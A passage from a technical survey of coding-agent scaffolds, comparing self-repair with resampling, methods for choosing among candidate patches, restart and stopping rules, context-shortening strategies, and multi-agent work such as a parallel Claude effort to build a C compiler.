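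The same mixture determines the success rate a repair method has to beat. After one attempt at each problem, 90% of the unsolved problems are hard. A fresh attempt at an unsolved problem succeeds 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, although the model solves half of all problems on its first try. A repair method that fixes 25% of failures would therefore beat resampling in this example.

Real tasks vary at least as much. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, found that GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of the tasks in eight attempts. Sixteen attempts raised that share only to 79.2%. If p had been 0.67 for every task, eight attempts would have solved 99.99%. For most of the remaining tasks, p must be close to zero, and more samples from the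 same model with the same prompt will rarely help.

### Early experiments with self-repair

Three methods from 2023 made self-repair popular. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own output and rewrites it. Reflexion has the model write notes on a failed attempt. Self-Debug shows the model its program together with the results of running it. The same year, Huang and colleagues warned that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback.

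*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with sampling an equal number of new programs. It tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a set of harder programming problems. In each run, the model wrote first drafts, then explained and repaired each one that failed. The gains from repair were modest. On APPS, repair with GPT-4 beat resampling by at most 8%, and repair with GPT-3.5 gave a small gain only when it started from many drafts.

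Repairing many drafts once each worked better than repairing a few drafts many times. With ten drafts and one repair each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct solution, and a draft that uses the wrong algorithm is hard to fix by editing.

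Olausson and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model's explanations of its own errors. They asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and had GPT-4 repair the programs from those explanations. The share of repairs that passed rose to 52.6%, from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. On competition problems, the hardest group, the programmers' explanations raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%, so most repairs still failed.

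### Repair on newer models

Arimbur tested seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four repairs per problem. Repair raised the pass rate by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

Repair rates varied widely with the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of the cases where the program ran and gave a wrong result. Unlike an undefined-name error, which identifies what is missing, a failed assertion leaves the model to find the mistake in its own reasoning.

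These gains are larger than a user would get. The same tests produced the error messages, determined when the loop stopped and set the final score, so each model had up to five attempts to pass the tests it was scored on. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 17.1 points, the largest on HumanEval, also includes recovery from a formatting problem. The model's reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting its code, which lowered its score on the first attempt.

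For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five new samples per problem and counted the problem as solved if any sample passed. Repair and resampling both used the grading tests, so the last two columns of this table are comparable.

| Model | First attempt | Up to four repairs | Any of five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
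| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair scored 4.9 to 14.0 percentage points higher than a single attempt. Compared with resampling, it ranged from 3.1 points lower to 3.6 points higher, a difference of at most six problems out of 164. The comparison is imperfect because the repair runs used no randomness.

Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling, but this is probably weak evidence that it is more efficient. The repair loop stopped at the first program that passed, while the resampling score required five programs for every problem, including those the model solved immediately. A resampling loop that also stopped at the first pass would have used far fewer tokens.

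The wording of the repair request mattered about as much as the choice between repair and resampling. When Arimbur asked the models to work out what the error meant and what caused it before fixing the code, the gain from two repairs rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3.7 to 7.3 for Qwen3, but only from 9.8 to 11.6 for the 8B model. Part of the increase may be chance, since the 70B model's first-attempt score varied by three points between runs.

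### How the old code affects the next attempt

A repair prompt contains the failed program and some evidence about why it failed. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, measured the effects of the program and the evidence separately, using three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 model-task pairs in which all eight earlier attempts had failed the visible tests. Under each condition, the model wrote four new programs per pair. A pair counted as solved only if at least one program passed both the visible and hidden tests.

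| What the prompt added to the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| The old code | 8 |
| The old code and generic advice in the same layout as the facts | 11 |
| The old code and facts from running it | 26 |

The old code alone made results worse. Adding facts from the tests offset this, but the combination did no better than resampling. The value of the facts is also less certain than the table suggests, because generic advice did better than facts in a smaller sample of different tasks.

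In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a similar experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 MBPP tasks with additional tests. Each model had up to eight retries.

| What the model received after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task only (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The old code and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
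| The old code and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

When revising with test output, the 1.5B model scored 12.2 points higher than with no retry but 6.1 points lower than with resampling. The 7B model did about equally well revising or resampling. Resampling used the fewest tokens at every model size, and adding a written diagnosis took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many.

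Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which the model makes small edits to its old program when it needs a different approach. When the prompt contained the old code, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for resampling. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect on the score, so prompt length doesn't explain the loss. The loss was largest for the models with the worst first attempts. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20.1% of the tasks on its first try, lost 13.8 points when the prompt contained its old code and a notice that it was wrong, while Qwen 7B, which solved 70.9%, lost 1.9 points.

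The two experiments had different results on whether test output helps beyond the old code alone. İşcan's tasks were harder, since eight attempts had already failed, and a concrete counterexample may matter more there. But repair did not clearly beat resampling in either experiment. Both used very small models and short functions, so they provide little evidence about leading models working on whole projects.

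Anchoring also occurs outside code and beyond the smallest models. In *Contextual Drag*, a 2026 paper on errors in a model's context, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answers to reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose steadily when the final answer was instead a majority vote over several fresh attempts.

### Larger models and other kinds of task

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 rounds of repair with 32 fresh attempts for 14 models. Lean is a language for mathematical proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so incorrect proofs cannot pass because of weak tests.

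Klingner and colleagues found that repair beat resampling by an average of 7.7 points on 50 competition problems, but scored an average of 1.4 points lower on 50 problems that depend on newly defined terms. Results on the second set varied widely by model. Repair scored 22 points higher than resampling for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8 higher for Nemotron 3 Super, but 8 lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 22 lower for Qwen 3.5 and 24 lower for Gemini 3 Flash. These results don't support their conclusion that repair consistently does better. With 50 problems per set, each problem is worth two points, so the small differences could be due to chance.

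A study of robot control suggests that some of the benefit people credit to feedback comes from better instructions. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. They collected 252 failed programs and gave the model up to five retries, resetting the scene each time.

| Retry method | Failures recovered |
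|---|---|
| Edit the old program, with advice for this failure | 21.4% |
| New program, no advice | 68.3% |
| New program, with advice for this failure | 85.3% |
| New program, with advice for a different failure | 86.1% |
| New program, with one fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |

The advice was a short rule such as "grasp the object before lifting". It helped a lot, but it worked equally well when it came from a failure other than the one being retried. The rules described how to do the task, so the model could have been given them from the start. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice into the first prompt, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, though the wording of the request also changed. Advice can also mislead, as in one task where the arm had to grip a nut by its rim but the rules said to grip objects at the center. Recovery on that task fell from 97.5% without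 advice to 82.5% with it.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) tested feedback on long web tasks carried out by several agents. With three attempts each, methods that had a model reflect on or criticise the failed run did no better than running the task again.

### Choosing among the candidates

Resampling leaves the scaffold with several programs, and it has to choose one without the grading tests that a pass@k score relies on.

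The simplest method is test filtering, which runs every candidate on the visible tests and discards those that fail. The scaffold can then choose among the remaining programs by voting. It runs them all on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs match those of the most others. Voting doesn't require known correct outputs, and it works when correct programs agree with each other while wrong ones produce different wrong outputs.

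Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *DOCE*, tested this on 50 programs per problem from CodeLlama-7B, using HumanEval with extra tests. A random choice was correct for 30.2% of the problems. Voting alone raised this to 49.5%, filtering alone to 59.7%, and filtering followed by voting to 70.1%. At least one of the 50 programs was correct for 76.2% of the problems. The voting used the inputs of the grading tests, though not their answers, and a real scaffold would have to generate its own inputs.

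Voting on outputs is harder for changes to a whole project, where a single patch can affect many functions. Kozuchi Agent, an open scaffold for software repair, makes eight runs, each producing a patch and its own tests. It then scores every patch on the tests from the other runs. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports 374 solved tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, while always picking a correct patch when one of the runs had produced it would have solved 408.

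Another method compares the text of the patches. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to patches that six systems submitted for each SWE-bench Verified task. Its program, PatchFusion, runs no tests and calls no model. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, picks a typical one from the strongest group, and then keeps only the edits that several patches share.

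Combining edits from several candidates can produce a correct patch even when every candidate is wrong. In one Django task, the command that opens a database shell started it with an empty set of environment variables, so the shell lost the user's settings. The fix needed changes both where Django prepares the variables and where it starts the shell. All six candidates failed, mostly because each changed only one of the two places. Each edit appeared in three patches, and PatchFusion combined the two edits into a working fix. However, agreement between candidates does not protect against a mistake that most of them share.

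A model can also act as judge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model reject patches that looked wrong and then compare the remaining ones in pairs. They chose the patch that won the most comparisons. A judge only slightly better than chance can still be useful, because the scaffold can ask it several times and take the majority vote. If it picks the better of two patches 60% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes is right 68% of the time. Votes from the same model usually share some errors, so the real improvement is smaller.

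The table shows how close these methods came to the best available candidate. The last column is the gain from choosing divided by the largest possible gain, (chosen − single) / (best − single).

| Experiment | Candidates | Single attempt | Chosen | Best candidate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, HumanEval with extra tests | 50 from one model | 30.2% | 70.1% | 76.2% | 87% |
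| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 8 from one model | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 6 from different systems | 79.2% (best system) | 85.2% | 88.6% | 64% |

For 89% of the tasks that Sunkaraneni and colleagues failed to solve, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better judge of the patches would have helped little. Mixing systems can help here because different models fail on different tasks. The six systems that Yang and colleagues combined would solve 47 more tasks than the best one alone if the judge always picked a correct patch.

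The judge's quality matters more when the candidates are good but hard to tell apart. Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed this with patches from Qwen3.6-27B, where a judge without access to the repository achieved 24% of the possible improvement and one with access achieved 40%. *SWE-World*, a 2026 paper on training coding agents, used a judge trained to predict the test report for a patch. Choosing among eight attempts with this judge raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two older judges reached only about 59%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a tournament among three attempts, which added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

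### Whether to restart a run that is still going

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before any result is available, so a scaffold might save money by abandoning bad runs early. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested this on 147,002 recorded runs by three models in OpenHands and SWE-agent. They trained several predictors to estimate from the first part of a run whether it would succeed.

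The predictors' scores separated easy tasks from hard ones to some extent, but did not separate successful runs from failed runs on the same task. Given the first 20,000 tokens of one successful and one failed attempt, a predictor scored the successful one higher about half the time, no better than guessing.

Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated restarts by replacing an abandoned run with another recorded attempt at the same task. The total budget was 75,000 tokens, so a run abandoned after 20,000 left 55,000 for its replacement. For Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, letting every run continue solved 46.2% of the tasks, while restarting the half with the lowest scores solved 41.5%. Continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 settings they tried.

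A new run has less to redo if it keeps some of the old run's work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast-RestartSmart, a system that passes the abandoned run's edits to the new one. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%. *SWE-Replay* (2026) goes further and starts new attempts from selected steps of earlier ones, which cut the cost of repeated sampling by up to 17.4%. Keeping edits can also anchor the new run to the old approach, so it makes most sense when the old run had found the right place in the code.

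### When a run should have stopped

Agents often continue long after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version. Among runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first edit to the source code was correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark.

With Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the median successful run lasted 48 steps, and 16 of them came after the patch was correct. With Laguna-XS.2, another open model, 57 of 95 steps came after that point. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a correct patch after nine steps and then typically took ten more. Running tests and other checks made up 48% to 63% of this extra work.

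The agent needs to do some checking because it doesn't know whether its patch is correct. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent broke it with later edits and submitted the broken version. In many other runs, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. This happened in 31% of Laguna's runs on a benchmark with several programming languages.

### Rules for repairing, resampling and stopping

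Repair is better than resampling when the error points to a specific fault, such as an undefined name, a syntax error or a type mismatch, and the model is capable enough to act on it. Repair is especially useful for an unfamiliar language, as in the Idris exercises, where new attempts would probably repeat the same mistakes. The prompt should ask the model to explain the cause of the error before changing the code.

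When a program runs but gives a wrong answer, it is worth trying one or two repairs before sampling a new attempt. A small model should go straight to resampling, particularly if its first attempts are usually poor. A new version that hardly differs from the last one and the same error several times in a row are both signs of anchoring. The C-to-Rust translator described earlier starts again after the fourth error of the same type. The new prompt should leave out the old code but include any facts about the task that the failure revealed, stated as plain requirements.

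If the budget allows several attempts, writing several drafts and repairing each once is better than repairing one draft many times. The scaffold also needs a way to choose between the drafts. Without useful tests, comparable outputs or a competent judge, extra drafts use more compute and bring little benefit. After eight failed attempts, changing the model or the information in the prompt is more promising than making a ninth.

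The number of repair rounds should depend on progress. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tests models on repairing software packages that fail to build on a different type of processor. It found that some models made most of their successful repairs in the first two rounds, while stronger models kept making more in later rounds. A scaffold can allow more rounds as long as the error changes and fewer tests fail.

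A long agent run should normally continue until it has produced something to test, even if it seems to be going badly early on. If the scaffold does restart the run, it should first save the edits and the list of relevant files.

Keeping the best version, as described earlier for fast code, also protects correct code. If a later edit makes a check fail and the agent can't fix it in a round or two, the scaffold can restore the last copy that passed. This would have kept broken attempts from replacing working GPU kernels in the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

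When the test that reproduces the problem and the project's existing tests all pass, the agent should review its changes once and submit them. Rerunning the same checks on unchanged code gives no new information unless the tests vary from run to run. If the agent still wants to edit the source code, it should first name the requirement the current version fails to meet.

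## Keeping long runs and teams of agents coherent

Most of the runs described so far took between a few dozen and a hundred steps. Agents now also do work that would take a person days, and the scaffold must keep that work consistent over hundreds of steps, many sessions or several agents at once.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

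The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

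The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to estimate how long a person would need. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained an error as large as the differences between people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

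A time horizon describes single tasks that a model has a 50% chance of failing, so it doesn't mean the model can run a project of that length unattended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

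### Why long runs go wrong

The simplest problem is that the record of a run outgrows the context window. Most of that record is tool output, which made up around 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent step, according to *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025). A scaffold that doesn't manage the record's length has to end the run when the window fills, often before the model has edited a file.

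Early decisions can also get lost. Suppose a user asks at the start for all times to be stored in UTC. After 150 steps the scaffold summarises the record but keeps only "add an event log" from the request, and the model then writes local times. The same can happen without a summary, because models make poor use of information in the middle of a very long input.

The third problem is in the code itself. If the model writes a function that wrongly numbers the months from 0 and a test with the same mistake, the test passes. Ten later functions may depend on the wrong numbering. Shortening the record doesn't fix the mistake and may remove the step that would have explained it.

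### Cutting and summarising

The scaffold that Fan and colleagues used to compare planning and tools also varied how it handles a long record. The fullest version works in stages:

1. The standing instructions, the task and the most recent steps stay in full.
2. When the record reaches 60% of the usable window, the scaffold cuts long tool results from the part in between. It saves each one in a file and leaves a short placeholder with its identifier.
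3. The model can request a saved result with a tool named `recall_event`.
4. If the record still exceeds 85% of the window, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest steps, and the summary replaces them.

Cutting old tool output needs no extra model call and leaves the model's own reasoning and commands in the record. But those keep growing, so cutting alone only delays when the context window fills. Repeatedly summarizing the record keeps it within a fixed size, though each summary takes an extra model call and loses some detail.

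Fan and colleagues compared this staged version with cutting alone, cutting with recall, summarising alone, and no shortening. The table shows how many percentage points each of the four methods added to the pass rate over no shortening, averaged across four models.

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | +35.7 | +9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | +15.9 | +7.5 |
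| 96,000 tokens | +5.5 | +4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | +2.7 | +2.8 |

The gain comes almost entirely from preventing runs from overflowing the context window. Without shortening, 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no run overflowed with any of the four methods. Most runs in the smallest window without shortening ended while the model was still looking for the right code, after a median of 20 to 30 steps.

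Shortening the context does not fully replace a larger window. With a 32,000-token window, Nemotron-3 550B solved only 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified without shortening and 51.4% to 58.4% with it, depending on the method. With a 128,000-token window, it solved 65.2% to 67.4% with the same four methods. The methods differed little in pass rate, but the staged version was the cheapest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, because early cutting often made a summary unnecessary.

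Models rarely used `recall_event` to retrieve what the scaffold had cut. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no run used it. Average use was 0.54 calls per task in the smallest window and 0.007 in the largest. Cutting with recall did better than cutting alone in 15 of 32 comparisons, worse in 14 and equally well in three. The 30B model used recall most, about 4.3 times per task on Terminal-Bench in the smallest window, and solved three fewer of the 89 tasks there than it did without the tool. One likely reason for the low use is that a model can usually reread the file or rerun the command, which also gives it the current state instead of an old copy.

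### When simple cutting is enough

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested an even simpler rule in SWE-agent, observation masking, which replaces every tool result more than ten steps old with a one-line note of how much it omitted. They compared it with summarization, which condenses 21 steps at a time and keeps the last ten in full. They ran both on all of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 250 steps. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

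| Model | Full record | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

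Masking cut the cost by more than half for four of the five configurations and usually changed the pass rate little. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, whose pass rate fell four points with masking and nine with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant, so developers should test the rule on their own model before adopting it.

Summaries cost more than masking partly because they made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the model to stop. Generating the summaries also made up as much as 7.2% of the cost, since each call processes text that doesn't qualify for the provider's lower rate for repeated input.

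The cheapest method combined the two, masking throughout and summarising only after 43 steps had accumulated. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. With summaries after 21 steps, the combination was no longer cheaper. The right settings depend on the scaffold. In OpenHands, keeping only ten steps lowered the pass rate drastically, while keeping 58 worked as well as summaries. OpenHands leaves failed edits in the record and SWE-agent removes them, so ten steps in OpenHands probably contain less useful information.

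Fan and colleagues found no such saving from cutting alone. With Nemotron-3 550B and a 128,000-token window, cutting cost $2.47 per SWE-bench task, compared with $2.08 without shortening. Their version waited until the record reached 85% of the window, whereas masking starts at the eleventh step. Cutting late prevents an overflow, but by then the old output has already been paid for many times.

### A very small window

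Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a rule that shortens tool results as they age. Once the input fills half of the context window, the rule keeps the four newest results complete and cuts older ones down to their beginning and end. Each time a result's age doubles, its character limit halves. In one Django task, the rule cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The scaffold also points out repeated failures to the model and blocks a few commands known to cause trouble. The comparison version kept everything and stopped when the window was full.

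These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task and a limit of 480 seconds:

| Context window | Solved with the full record | Solved with the age rule and other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the new version made up about half of the difference between the 43 tasks solved there and the 102 solved in the largest. It did so by working longer, making twice as many model calls and running about 3.5 times as long. The same settings also helped three other models in that window. Devstral, for instance, solved 53 tasks instead of 22. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from the shortening and how much from the warnings about repeated failures.

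A window of 20,480 tokens is unusually small. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool definitions alone would fill most of it, so the result matters mostly to people who run a small model on their own hardware. With a large window, the choice of method has little effect on the pass rate, both here and in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and the main reason to shorten the record is cost.

### Notes, fresh sessions and sub-agents

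A scaffold can also keep important information outside the record, where no later cut can remove it. The task list described earlier does this for the plan. For work that lasts several sessions, the agent can keep a progress file in the repository. If the work on the `export --month` command from the planning example stopped halfway, the file might look like this:

```
Goal:     export --month 2026-03 writes only that month's expenses
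Decided:  an empty month gives an empty file (user's choice)
Done:     date function; tests pass for 1 March, 31 March, 1 April
Failed:   comparing dates as text (older entries use 14/03/2026)
Next:     connect the option, then run the full test suite
```

The "Decided" line records a choice that nobody could work out from the code. The "Failed" line keeps the next session from retrying the same approach. The "Done" line names the tests so the next session can run them instead of relying on the note. A note that wrongly reports a step as finished misleads every session that reads it.

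With such a file, the scaffold can end a session on purpose and start a new one with an empty record. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a scaffold from early 2026 that does little else. An endless loop starts Claude Code in a fresh container with the same prompt each time. The agent reads the project's notes, picks a small task, finishes it, updates the notes and stops. Because each session started with an empty record, the agents spent a good deal of time finding their way around the project.

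Sub-agents, like the debugging ones described earlier, apply the same idea within one session. If the main agent asks "Where does the program read dates, and in which formats?", the sub-agent might process 60,000 tokens of code to answer, but the main record grows only by the question and a few lines of reply. The main agent can't see what the sub-agent overlooked, so the reply should include file names and line numbers that the main agent can check. The debugger experiments gave mixed evidence on whether delegation improves results.

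### Mistakes that carry over to the next request

Developers seldom make just one request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Together, the requests in a chain rebuild changes that the projects' developers made. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, works on the code left by the previous request, and is never told whether the hidden tests passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests.

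The ten models, run in mini-SWE-agent with eight attempts per chain, completed 51% of the chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%. The average was 39% under a stricter rule, which also requires that every request succeed at its own step and that no passing test ever break.

A small failure rate is enough to produce these figures. When every earlier request in a chain has succeeded, the next one fails about 3% to 6% of the time. The chance of 20 successes in a row is then between 29% (0.94²⁰) and 54% (0.97²⁰), close to the range of the strict scores.

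Requests fail more often when earlier requests are still failing. The next table shows how often a request succeeded, by the number of earlier requests still failing.

| Model | Chains completed | None failing | One failing | Two failing | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
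| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some of this decline occurs because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests on the developers' own code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the broken code.

The cause is undetected mistakes, not the overall quality of the agents' code. When all earlier requests had passed their tests, the agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of one point. They did so without memory of the earlier conversations, which suggests that fresh sessions do little harm when the starting code is correct.

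The most common mistake for nine of the ten models was breaking something unrelated to the request. In 23% to 43% of attempts, an agent's work on a later request broke a test that had passed before. The agents also left out parts of the specification and accepted their work because their own tests passed. Over the rest of the chain of requests, they repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

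Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models in three other scaffolds: Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. None of the models completed more chains than in mini-SWE-agent, several completed fewer, and they failed at largely the same requests. These scaffolds offer more tools and handle long records better, but they provide no information about the hidden requirement that the agent missed.

Using a second agent as a reviewer was not reliable either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them correct, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

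Information from outside did help. When a request failed and the model was told that verification had failed, one repair attempt raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests. However, the extra round also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which some test broke along the way. Naming the failing test once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message. Starting again from the same code without any message did not help.

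In the experiment the message came from the hidden tests. Users don't have those, but they can still try each feature before asking for the next one. Occasional false alarms do little damage, since rejecting one correct result in ten lowered completion by at most two points. The benchmark covers only Python, and language models wrote the specifications, so the percentages may not carry over to other projects.

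### Several agents on one codebase

Several agents can work on a project at the same time if each has its own copy of the code. They combine their changes with git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Git automatically merges changes to different lines and reports a conflict when two changes touch the same lines. It can't detect a conflict in meaning. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name elsewhere, git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program no longer runs. The project's tests therefore have to run again after every merge.

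Adding agents also helps only with work that can proceed side by side. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup for *n* workers if a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, Amdahl's law gives 16 agents a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/16), or 4. The real speedup is lower because the formula ignores merging and the time each agent spends reading the project.

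Carlini's project shows both the benefit and the limit. In early 2026, he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust, without internet access and without a coordinating agent. Each agent worked as follows:

1. It claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent chose another.
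2. It did the work in its own container.
3. It fetched the other agents' changes, resolved any conflicts, uploaded the result and deleted the file.

Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents processed 2 billion input tokens and wrote 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

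Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and their output. The test program printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on one line so that a simple search would find them. Because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

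While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one large task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so the agents could again look for different bugs in different files.

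Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features, which was also the most common mistake in BOBA. Carlini added an automatic check that blocked such changes, but he still could not get the agents past several limits. Linux on ordinary PCs needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32, so their compiler uses GCC for that part. Even with all optimization turned off, GCC produces faster programs than the agents' compiler does.

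The compiler would have taken a person far longer than Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The project got past that limit because tests divided it into many small tasks, each with a clear result. Few other projects have such thorough test suites and a finished program to compare with. Carlini reports no run with a single agent on the same budget, so his account doesn't show what the other 15 contributed beyond speed. Before adding agents, a designer should check that the project has enough separate failing tests for all of them. If it doesn't, one agent doing the tasks in order avoids merging and costs less.

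## Checking that passing code is correct

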